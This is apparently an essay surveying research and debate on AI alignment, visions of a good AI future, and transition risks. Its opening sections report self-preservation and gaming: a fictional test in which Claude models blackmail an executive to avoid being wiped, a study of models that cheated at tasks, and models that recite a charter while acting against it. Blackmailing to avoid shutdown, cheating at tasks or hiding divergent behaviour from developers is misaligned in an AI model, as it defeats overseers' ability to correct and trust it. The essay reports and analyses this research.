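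One of the study's main limits is that its models were small and far behind current systems, and the researchers had the money for only one training run of each. The study also tested the models by having them pick option A or B, which is very different from carrying out a plan over several hours. The post-training left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that leading companies now use, in which a model practises on problems and the training strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. The gains from post-training were also fragile. An earlier write-up of the work, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that after further training on harmless material, the models drifted back towards their earlier scores, which were good for some models and bad for others.

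### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic has studied the same question in much larger models, starting from a test in which its own model resorted to blackmail. In one version of the test, which is fictional, an AI agent that can read and send a company's emails learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

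In the full technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly attribute the misbehaviour to a gap in post-training. Claude 4's safety training was nearly all chat, with hardly any examples of the model using tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it according to expectations learned in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. As evidence, they report that in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when they gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, as though the safety training had become tied to one character.

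The researchers then trained the model on AI-written stories whose AI characters follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests, although the stories were not about blackmail. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some stories describe how an AI character sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation, so the training text includes the character's reasons as well as its actions. The improvement from this kind of document training persisted after later reinforcement learning.

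Stories were only part of the remedy. When the team trained Claude on examples of an AI resisting temptations closely resembling those in the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values, it fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in the test. However, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

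These experiments show that new stories can improve a model's behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that old stories caused the blackmail. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have had to pretrain a Claude without any science fiction. The model could also have learned about blackmail from thrillers with only human characters.

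### How much later training matters

The AI Futures Project has a stake in this argument, because critics have told it that its scenario, *AI 2027*, might help to cause the disaster it describes. Its 2025 reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that pretraining has much less influence on a model's values than later training does. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which is uncommon among writers and even less common among fictional robots. The group expected reinforcement learning on hard problems to take up a growing share of training, and to produce models that care about succeeding at tasks and treat everything else as an annoying constraint. If that is right, the main danger comes from the behavior companies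 reward during training.

The group also pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents about how often Claude cheats at tasks. Claude then cheated more, but even simple post-training that addressed this behaviour removed most of the effect. The group added that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of text, and that worried companies can filter their data. It admitted that if bad stories make AI worse, good ones should make it better, and said this would be great news.

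Two studies from 2026 mostly support the group's position. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small commercial reasoning model. One was trained on about 340 million tokens of the good synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues had made, one on about as many tokens of the bad ones, and one on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, but not safety training, which could have confounded the comparison. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same in most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. The exceptions were a version of the blackmail test, where the model trained on good documents did better, and a test of concern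 for human well-being, where the model trained on bad ones did better. In tests where the models acted as agents, there was no significant difference on average.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to 110 billion parameters an invented job, choosing which ship to send on a trading run. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The team then trained all of them on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later led to different choices, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit models took the cheapest option 92% of the time. The documents therefore determined how the models interpreted ambiguous examples, which is roughly what supporters of alignment midtraining hope for.

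But when the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which a dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the charter models followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation they still recited and endorsed the charter. A developer who only talked to such a model would not notice the change.

Anthropic traces the blackmail to a situation that post-training had missed, and the AI Futures Project says post-training usually overrides pretraining where it applies. Both could be right, in which case the influence of pretraining depends on how often models meet situations that their post-training doesn't cover. This could happen a lot as companies give AI agents longer and stranger jobs. Nobody knows whether the characters from pretraining will still matter as reinforcement learning grows, and the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model* treats this as an open question.

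The experiments show that text about AI can change a model's behaviour if later training doesn't override the effect. They don't establish that existing science fiction makes today's AI more dangerous. In the most direct test, Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from a small model's training data, which lowered the score after post-training from 34% to 28%. But their blocklist removed news and safety research as well as novels. Novelists have little reason to stop writing about evil robots, but it makes sense for developers to check the text they train models on, especially late in training.

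### How visions of the future influence people

Company leaders write about the future too, and their readers include people who can fund or regulate AI. Scholars of science and technology use the term *sociotechnical imaginary* for a picture of a desirable future that institutions promote and many people come to share. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies the idea to two essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI head Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei.

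Barkett finds four habits in both. First, the writers deny being prophets but still make prophecies. Amodei, for instance, criticises AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, but predicts a doubling of the human lifespan. Second, they present AI as the next step in history, as if nobody had chosen to fund it. Altman, for example, moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age". Third, they acknowledge risks, but in Barkett's view this changes nothing. Fourth, they make their companies seem necessary while leaving out competitors, investors and revenue. Futures in which AI develops at a different pace, or under different institutions, "simply do not appear".

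The criticism of the silence about money is fair, and anyone can check it. The complaint about concessions is less convincing. Barkett's own test is whether an admission narrows the claims that follow, and Amodei's list of bottlenecks seems to pass, because it is his reason for expecting AI's benefits to take years instead of arriving at once. The alternatives did not stay invisible either, since Amodei discussed stopping or slowing AI in January 2026 and argued against both.

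*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a warning about extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each text treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy, and that this leaves little room for adjusting policy as evidence comes in. "Fixed" seems too strong, though, because MIRI's forecast of disaster is conditional on governments failing to act.

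Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in policy. A 2023 American executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models needed oversight, which they read as a belief that more computing means more danger. A 2025 order described AI as a race for national leadership, much as Andreessen might. But officials could have chosen a computing threshold simply because computing is easy to measure. The MIRI text dates from 2025, so it can't have influenced the 2023 order, though older versions of its ideas could have. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

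Stories about AI more plausibly influence its development by attracting investment and talent, which can help to make a promise about the technology come true. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI are especially effective at this because they concern a distant and vague future, so nobody can show that they have failed. This description fit better when all the promises were distant. Amodei said that powerful AI would prove unsolved theorems, and AI has since done so, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole vision as hype, though it doesn't show that the promises about democracy or poverty will come true.

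Close reading can show what a text contains, what it omits and which assumptions it shares with other texts. Combined with dates, it can also rule out some claims of influence, as with the MIRI text, but it can't show that anybody changed their mind. Barkett acknowledges this and describes the essays as attempts to fix a vision in place, without claiming that they succeeded. To test for influence, researchers could interview the officials who drafted a law, trace its wording through successive drafts, or have people read different essays and compare the policies they then support. Even these methods would provide weaker evidence than the experiments on language models, because researchers can't control everything legislators have read the way they control the text used to train each model.

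## What a good society with advanced AI would be, and what to aim for

The essays by Amodei and Altman describe societies that people might want to live in, and readers can judge them as proposals whether or not they have changed any official's mind. Such descriptions are rare. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told the 80,000 Hours podcast, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

### Three accounts of success

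*Machines of Loving Grace* is the most detailed attempt to describe a good society with advanced AI. Amodei considers how much greater intelligence would help in five areas (physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning) and what would still slow progress in each. The obstacles he discusses include slow experiments, missing data, human institutions, systems too chaotic to predict and the laws of physics.

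He is most confident about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives over half the progress in the field. Scientists could often have made these discoveries earlier. For example, they had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If the main constraint is a shortage of clever people making connections, AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that it could fit a century into one year, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. He predicts that medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and extend lives to about 150 years.

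Amodei is less certain about AI's effects on societies than on biology. His "dream scenario" for poverty is that poor countries grow by 20% a year, half of it from economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, the region's income per person would rise from $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take roughly the full ten. The East Asian economies he cites as a precedent grew by about 10% a year.

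He thinks that people get most of their meaning from relationships, and that it matters little if an AI could do their hobbies better. He finds the economic question harder. He expects the present economic system to stop making sense once AI does nearly everything more cheaply than people can. His guesses about a replacement range from a universal basic income to an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to humans, and he doesn't choose between them. His account assumes that AI is aligned and that somebody will work out how to share the proceeds.

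In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) describes a calmer change. He expects intelligence and energy to be abundant in the 2030s, but thinks people will still "love their families, express their creativity, play games ...". Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but society would get rich fast enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He expects people to invent new jobs, partly because they care about what other people think and do, but not much about machines. To reach this society, he wants developers to first solve the alignment problem, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it.

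Most of the difficulty lies in those two steps, and Altman says little about how to take either. By alignment he means getting AI to act on what people "collectively really want over the long-term". This is much harder than getting it to do what its users intend, and it assumes that there is something people collectively want. The second step depends on whether whoever completes the first is willing to share. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it clearly won't be.

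Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, starts roughly where the other two stop. He supposes that humanity has built superintelligence safely and used it well, and asks what people would live for once nobody needs their efforts for any practical purpose. He calls this condition "post-instrumental". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were shallow by comparison, because they still had scarcity and sickness and only handled them better.

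In a review of *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom's "deep redundancy" goes much further than the loss of jobs. People without jobs could still exercise to get fit or study to learn. In Bostrom's world, tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, and brain editing could give them knowledge without study. This is a problem for Amodei's relaxed view of hobbies. He says he would happily spend a day getting faster at cycling up a mountain, even though other people are much better at it. But if he could become faster overnight without training, he would need another reason to train.

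Bostrom is still optimistic. AI could design absorbing challenges for people, which he calls "artificial purpose", and their lives could contain enough pleasure and beauty to make up for any lack of meaning. He also questions whether their lives would lack meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory requires a meaningful life to produce something of value, which would be impossible if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this view against rival theories of meaning, and never explains how much pleasure would compensate for how much lost meaning. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether the inhabitants of deep utopia are better off than people with more left to do, or just more comfortable, like the citizens in Huxley's novel.

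### The argument that a great future is a narrow target

Amodei finds something "overdetermined" about his vision, as if most people who tried to imagine a good world would imagine roughly the same one. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues at length against that kind of convergence.

It starts with a scale on which extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A *eutopia* scores at least 0.9 and a "mostly-great" future at least 0.5. Values between 0 and 1 are defined by comparison with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.5 to someone who is indifferent between it and a coin toss that gives either the best feasible future or extinction.

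Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Anyone who scores this society below 0.5 would rather toss a coin between the best feasible future and everyone's death than accept it. Most people would surely refuse the toss, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive.

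1. A society can make a moral mistake that costs it much of its value without noticing.
2. Future societies will face many questions on which they could make such a mistake, and wealth and freedom won't answer these questions for them.
3. The value of a future is more like the product of its scores on these questions than like their average, so a single bad score can ruin it.
4. Most plausible moral views, once someone makes them precise, count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best.
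5. So humanity is unlikely to reach a mostly-great future unless people deliberately aim for one.

History supports the first premise. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not think these practices wrong. Many people believe that the present is a moral catastrophe too, though they disagree about why. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, and others to the tens of billions of animals in factory farms. It is hard to deny that serious mistakes are common, but it is much less clear whether they typically deprive a society of more than half its possible value.

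For the second premise, Moorhouse and MacAskill list questions such as how many people there should be, who should own the resources of other star systems, and what makes a life go well. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a life go well, but the disagreement has made little practical difference, because health and education help people on nearly any theory. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between the theories. For example, it might fill its planets with machines that do nothing but feel bliss. This would be an excellent outcome if only experience matters, but it would waste almost all of the planets' potential if knowledge and friendship matter too.

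To illustrate the third premise with numbers, suppose the value of a future depends on six factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety, fairness, the treatment of digital minds and the use of resources.

| Scores on the six factors | Value if the scores average | Value if the scores multiply |
|---|---|---|
| All at 98% | 98% | 89% |
| All at 80% | 80% | 26% |
| Five at 100%, one at 10% | 85% | 10% |
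| Five at 100%, one at zero | 83% | 0 |

If how good a society is depends on six factors multiplied together, a society that scores 80% on each achieves only about a quarter of what it could have. To reach half, it would need about 89% on each. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a model with five factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. The average result is about 3% of the maximum. Three-quarters of futures score below 3.4%, and only one in a thousand scores above 48%.

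They compare this to a person's life. Someone with money, friends and good physical health who suffers from severe depression may be only one problem away from a superb life, but their wellbeing may be much closer to average. The comparison is persuasive for moderate flaws, but multiplication gives strange results at the extremes. If variety is one of the factors, a world of a hundred billion happy and free but identical people scores zero, which makes it no better than extinction. The model also has no scores below zero, although a future full of suffering could be worse than no future. It illustrates how flaws can compound, but the exact percentages don't mean much.

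### A rich and free society with one large mistake

A society could be like common-sense utopia for its hundred billion humans but treat digital minds as property, the way people treat software now. Ten trillion of these minds would do its work, and companies would start them up for a task and delete them afterwards. The minds could be conscious and still never complain, because their designers had made them unable to.

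If the factors multiply and this society scores 10% for its treatment of digital minds, it achieves at most 10% of its potential. Simple addition gives a result that is just as bad. If each digital mind counts as much as a person, and the digital lives are worth nothing when they could have been as good as the human ones, the society has 0.1 trillion good lives out of a possible 10.1 trillion, or about 1%. If each digital mind suffers even a hundredth as much as each human flourishes, the total is zero, even though the humans could sincerely call their society a utopia.

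The result depends on the assumption that the minds are conscious. If they feel nothing, owning them is harmless, and the dangerous mistake is giving them full rights. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a society that gives digital beings the vote on equal terms with humans. The digital beings multiply faster than humans, so they soon hold most of the votes and control nearly everything. If human values matter in some special way, this could lose almost everything worthwhile. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that questions like this often have no safe answer. That seems slightly too pessimistic here, since a society unsure about consciousness could protect digital minds from suffering without letting them vote. This would avoid the worst of both mistakes, though people who think it wrong to own or rule over a conscious being would still object.

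### Objections to the scale

If value adds up instead of multiplying, how hard a good future is to reach depends on what is being added. If the factors average, as in the middle column of the table, one bad score does limited damage and a good future is much easier to reach. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that adding value across resources, which is a more common view, makes the target even narrower than multiplying does. If twice as many galaxies of flourishing people are twice as good, a perfect society that stays in the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. To get close to the best possible future, humanity would also have to put nearly all of those galaxies to the best use, which is probably far better than most other uses.

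Views like this have the alarming implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would see this as a reason to reject such views and hold instead that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point more galaxies add very little.

The answer in *No Easy Eutopia* depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution covers such a short stretch of the curve that the stretch is almost straight, and each extra galaxy counts for about as much as the last. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, common-sense utopia can score well. But if good and bad things have separate limits, horrors around a single star could bring a civilisation spread over 10²² stars below 0.5. Subtracting the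 bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this and makes a mostly-great future easy to reach. The drawback is that a future with millions of galaxies of misery, exactly offset by joy elsewhere, would count as mostly great if one happy solar system were added.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the more easygoing views largely because of such odd results. But the linear views they find more plausible imply that we should gamble a wonderful world on a 0.001% chance of a better one, which is at least as odd. A reader could reasonably trust any of these formulas less than the judgment that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the future could be.

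Moral pluralists raise a different objection, that freedom, beauty and happiness may have no common measure. If so, it makes no sense to ask what fraction of the best feasible future a society achieves. *No Easy Eutopia* sets these views aside. In a note to its sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that most people today probably have no values that fit such a scale. Their argument therefore applies only to people whose values do fit. A pluralist can still accept that a rich society could be making a terrible mistake, but not that it has lost 90% of the value it could have had.

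People who are unsure which moral view is right also have to find a way to put rival views on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans. The cautious one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. One way of combining the views rates the ambitious plan far worse than extinction, and another rates it far better than the cautious plan. So a government can't yet use the theory to decide how much risk to run for the sake of a better future.

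Scoring futures as fractions of the best possible one can also make good futures sound bad. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, someone who appears to be Moorhouse concedes that a tiny fraction sounds barren, even though it could describe a world much happier than ours.

Still, the scale can affect which work to prioritise. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe and that, if it does, it will achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Eliminating all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of that value. Making the surviving futures perfect would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. But nearly all of this difference depends on the assumed 10%. If survivors would instead achieve 80% of what is possible, both changes would add 16%. The calculation also measures only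 how much there is to gain, and it may be far harder to improve a distant society than to prevent a pandemic. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark of priority".

### Trade between people who disagree

*Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people might find a narrow moral target by aiming for it, as engineers did with flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed for those arrangements.

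Nearly everyone might come to agree on what is good and want to bring it about. Amodei hopes for something similar. He thinks that simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy lead, step by step, to democracy and the rule of law. Forethought is doubtful, because most agreement today is about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to do with them. People's views may also be close now only because they haven't developed them very far, and AI advisers could help them go much further, in different directions.

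Greater wealth might make people more generous, but the evidence so far is weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people would be satisfied with common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Trade could also help the society that mistreats its digital minds. If the minds' owners don't care how they are treated, and treating them well costs little, a minority that does care could pay the owners to do so. The minds themselves own nothing, so their welfare would depend on whether such a minority exists and has something to offer.

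Trade works less well when both sides want as much as possible of different things. Two religions that each want all resources for the worship of their own god have little to exchange. A majority can also ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs. A hedonist might consider these the best goods money can buy, but most rich countries have criminalised them. And if a few people hold all the power, the people with the best values may be excluded from any trade.

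Threats could do even more damage. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover pays. Suppose 1% of all resources go to carrying out such threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses only about two percentage points of its value. If they count a hundred times as much, its total value falls below zero. Laws against extortion would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with very different values could agree on them.

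In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after considering the case for trade and convergence, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after a closer look. These are rough personal judgments, but they suggest that, on his view, institutions for bargaining could matter about as much as anyone's theory of the good.

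### Aiming without a blueprint

If every generation's utopia looks bad to its descendants, building ours would be unwise. Philosophers have suggested several things to aim for instead.

Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), argued that people who rebuild a whole society from a blueprint change so much at once that they can't tell which change caused which harm, and end up silencing critics to protect the plan. He recommended "piecemeal engineering": finding the worst evils, trying a remedy for each and correcting it if it fails. Kelly's protopia, a world that gets slightly better every year, is a similar idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia*, MacAskill replies that the arrival of superintelligence will bring many enormous problems at once, and that solving the most urgent one first gives no guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser.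 Piecemeal engineering also relies on being able to correct mistakes, so it works very well for a tax or a school system but is much less useful for a decision that nobody can reverse.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that no single society could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor. He proposed a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities as they please. A community may be communist or monastic if its members are free to leave, and the state only protects people from force, theft and fraud. This avoids having to choose a single vision, and it lets people learn from each other's experiments. But it relies heavily on the right to leave. Children can't easily use that right, and a digital mind designed to love obedience would never want to, so the society with ten trillion such minds could let them all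 leave without losing any.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and MacAskill have promoted a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be before trying to build it. MacAskill now treats this as one version of a broader idea, *viatopia*, a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future will be. He compares aiming for viatopia to a teenager with no career in mind choosing a good education to keep options open.

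To make this more concrete, MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things, such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's *societal* primary goods are the equivalent for whole societies. His list has five:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
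- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He adds some conditions that would help a society steer. These include keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, letting better arguments win over time, and keeping society stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

### When the goods conflict

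Stability can conflict with keeping options open. Suppose that in 2060 every country signs a treaty that forbids anyone to claim resources outside the solar system until the world has spent a century debating how to divide them. The treaty keeps options open, because without it the first settlers could take nearly everything that humanity will ever have. To last a century, it has to be hard to change. Thirty years later, scientists establish that digital minds are conscious. These minds are by then most of the conscious beings in the solar system, but they have no part in the debate because the treaty gives only humans a say and is hard to change.

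If a simple majority can amend the treaty, it can admit the digital minds, but an impatient majority could also send out the settlers. If an amendment needs near-unanimity, a few countries that profit from digital labour can keep the minds out indefinitely. A sensible compromise would make reversible changes easy and irreversible ones hard, and give most rules an expiry date. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the measures for keeping options open. But people may disagree about which changes are reversible. For example, an amendment giving ten trillion digital minds the vote could be repealed in principle, but the minds could outvote any attempt to do so.

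Viatopia can also be criticised as vague. Everyone favours abundance and safety, so a list that contains both settles few arguments. MacAskill criticises piecemeal engineering for giving no guidance on whether to speed up AI or slow it down, but his list has the same problem. Faster AI would bring abundance and technology sooner but would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, and he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. He could reply that delay is usually temporary, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a good argument for caution, but it rests on the difference between reversible and irreversible losses and doesn't need the concept of viatopia. Viatopia does rule some things out, including a permanent world government built around one ideology and a scramble for space in which the first to arrive keeps everything.

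Another objection is that societies don't need a common aim. Hardly anyone has tried to make the whole world rich, yet the pursuit of private gain has made it vastly richer. Competing societies could similarly discover good ways to live, without a central body deciding what counts as good. Amodei has some sympathy with decentralisation, at least in economics, where he doubts that even a very capable AI could plan a whole economy. *Convergence and Compromise* replies that markets serve those who can pay, which excludes digital servants and people who don't yet exist. Competition may also commit everyone to a future that nobody chose. Trade and experiment therefore seem better as parts of a viatopia than as a replacement for it, and MacAskill's own list includes the gains from trade.

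Finally, someone has to decide when the long reflection ends. The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the idea, has argued that it would take something like a world government to hold everyone back for that long. Such a government would have an obvious interest in declaring that the debate needed more time. A reflection that delayed medicine as well as the settlement of space would also be very hard to justify, because about 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that Amodei expects AI to cure.

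The method of deciding could matter as much as the timing. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that different voting and bargaining procedures can produce very different futures from the same set of opinions. They also suggest a reason to choose the procedure early. Nobody yet knows what they would want after long reflection, so people might accept a fair process that they would reject once they knew it would go against them. If they are right, it would be best to agree before the wait starts on how to end it, though people alive now would then be writing the rules for everyone who comes later.

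## The argument that the transition is the main danger

A long reflection needs a society safe enough to spend decades thinking. Many people who write about AI believe that reaching such a society is the hard part. They often express this by saying that the transition is the main danger, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### Three claims in the same words

Some people who call the transition to advanced AI the main danger mean that most of the risk of existential catastrophe falls within the years or decades of the transition, and that the chance of one in each later century is small.

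Others mean that hardship will come before a good ending. The economist John Maynard Keynes made the classic case for this in "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930). He argued that machines were replacing workers faster than the economy could find new work for them, and called the resulting unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times richer and might work fifteen hours a week. He was roughly right about wealth, but working hours have fallen much less than he predicted. A temporary phase can also last a lifetime. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later, after most of the people who had started work in 1780 had died.

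Still others mean that choices made during the transition will determine which end state follows. In 1945, for example, the victors of the Second World War gave five countries a veto in the United Nations Security Council, and those five seats still come with one.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A peaceful and prosperous transition could still end with digital minds permanently owned as property. A terrible depression could end in full recovery. An engineered disease could kill everyone during an economic boom. The remedies also differ, since income support helps unemployed people a lot but doesn't stop a pandemic. Most of the philosophical argument is about the claim that risk is concentrated.

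### From Sagan to Amodei

The idea that a technological species must survive one especially dangerous period comes mainly from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who spent much of the 1980s warning about nuclear winter. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined that life on many worlds develops intelligence, then science, then the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations limit what they do with this power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

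The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why it matters so much that humanity survives a dangerous period. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the generations that could have lived while the Earth remains habitable. In 2011 he wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely for the next few centuries.

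In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by about 2120 at one in six, with AI alone contributing one in ten and all natural causes together one in 10,000. He also argued that risk this high can't last, because humanity will either bring it under control or succumb to it. That is true, but it shows only that if people are still around in several thousand years, the risk must have fallen at some point, not that they are likely to survive that long.

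Amodei expects the dangerous period to last years rather than centuries. *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei thinks humanity is entering that stage now, and that the next few years will be the hardest.

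### Five dangers that pull against one another

Amodei names five things that a government should worry about if his 50 million AI geniuses appeared:

1. The geniuses could have goals of their own and overpower everyone else.
2. They could obey orders, including those of terrorists who want to kill millions of people.
3. A dictator or a company could use them to seize power.
4. They could take part peacefully in the economy and still cause mass unemployment or extreme concentrations of wealth.
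5. The rapid changes they bring about could destabilise society in ways that nobody has foreseen.

AI could raise the risk of catastrophe without any AI misbehaving, for example by helping terrorists. Amodei argues that people who could make a biological weapon seldom want to, because someone with a doctorate in virology usually has a career, self-discipline and a lot to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale, and it killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, but it failed to make biological weapons. A patient AI tutor could give such people the skill they lack. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. Other barriers are also weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

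He thinks the best objection is that few people who want to commit mass murder would have the patience for a project lasting months, or would choose a weapon that could infect them too. He calls this flimsy protection, because such a motive "only has to materialize once".

The dangers are harder to deal with because reducing one can increase another. Building AI carefully takes time, and democracies that take too long could fall behind authoritarian states. The AI weapons and surveillance that would let democracies defend themselves could also help their own leaders become tyrants. If many people lose their jobs, governments will have to handle the other dangers amid public anger. A government therefore can't simply take the strongest available measure against each danger.

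All of this is a good argument that risk is high or soon will be. Amodei says much less about why it would fall afterwards, although he promises "a hugely better world on the other side". His discussion of biology gives some reason to doubt that it would. He has limited hopes for defence, because a disease spreads by itself, whereas vaccines and treatment require people to organise quickly. If attack stays easier than defence, the threat from terrorists with AI tutors will outlast the transition.

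### A century of change in ten years

Any one of these problems might be manageable with enough time, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that there won't be enough. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while on their estimate the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing over 500 times as fast. Once AI's contribution to research rivals that of humans, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. According to a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, they would expect this even without recursive self-improvement, and even if developers soon stopped adding computing power.

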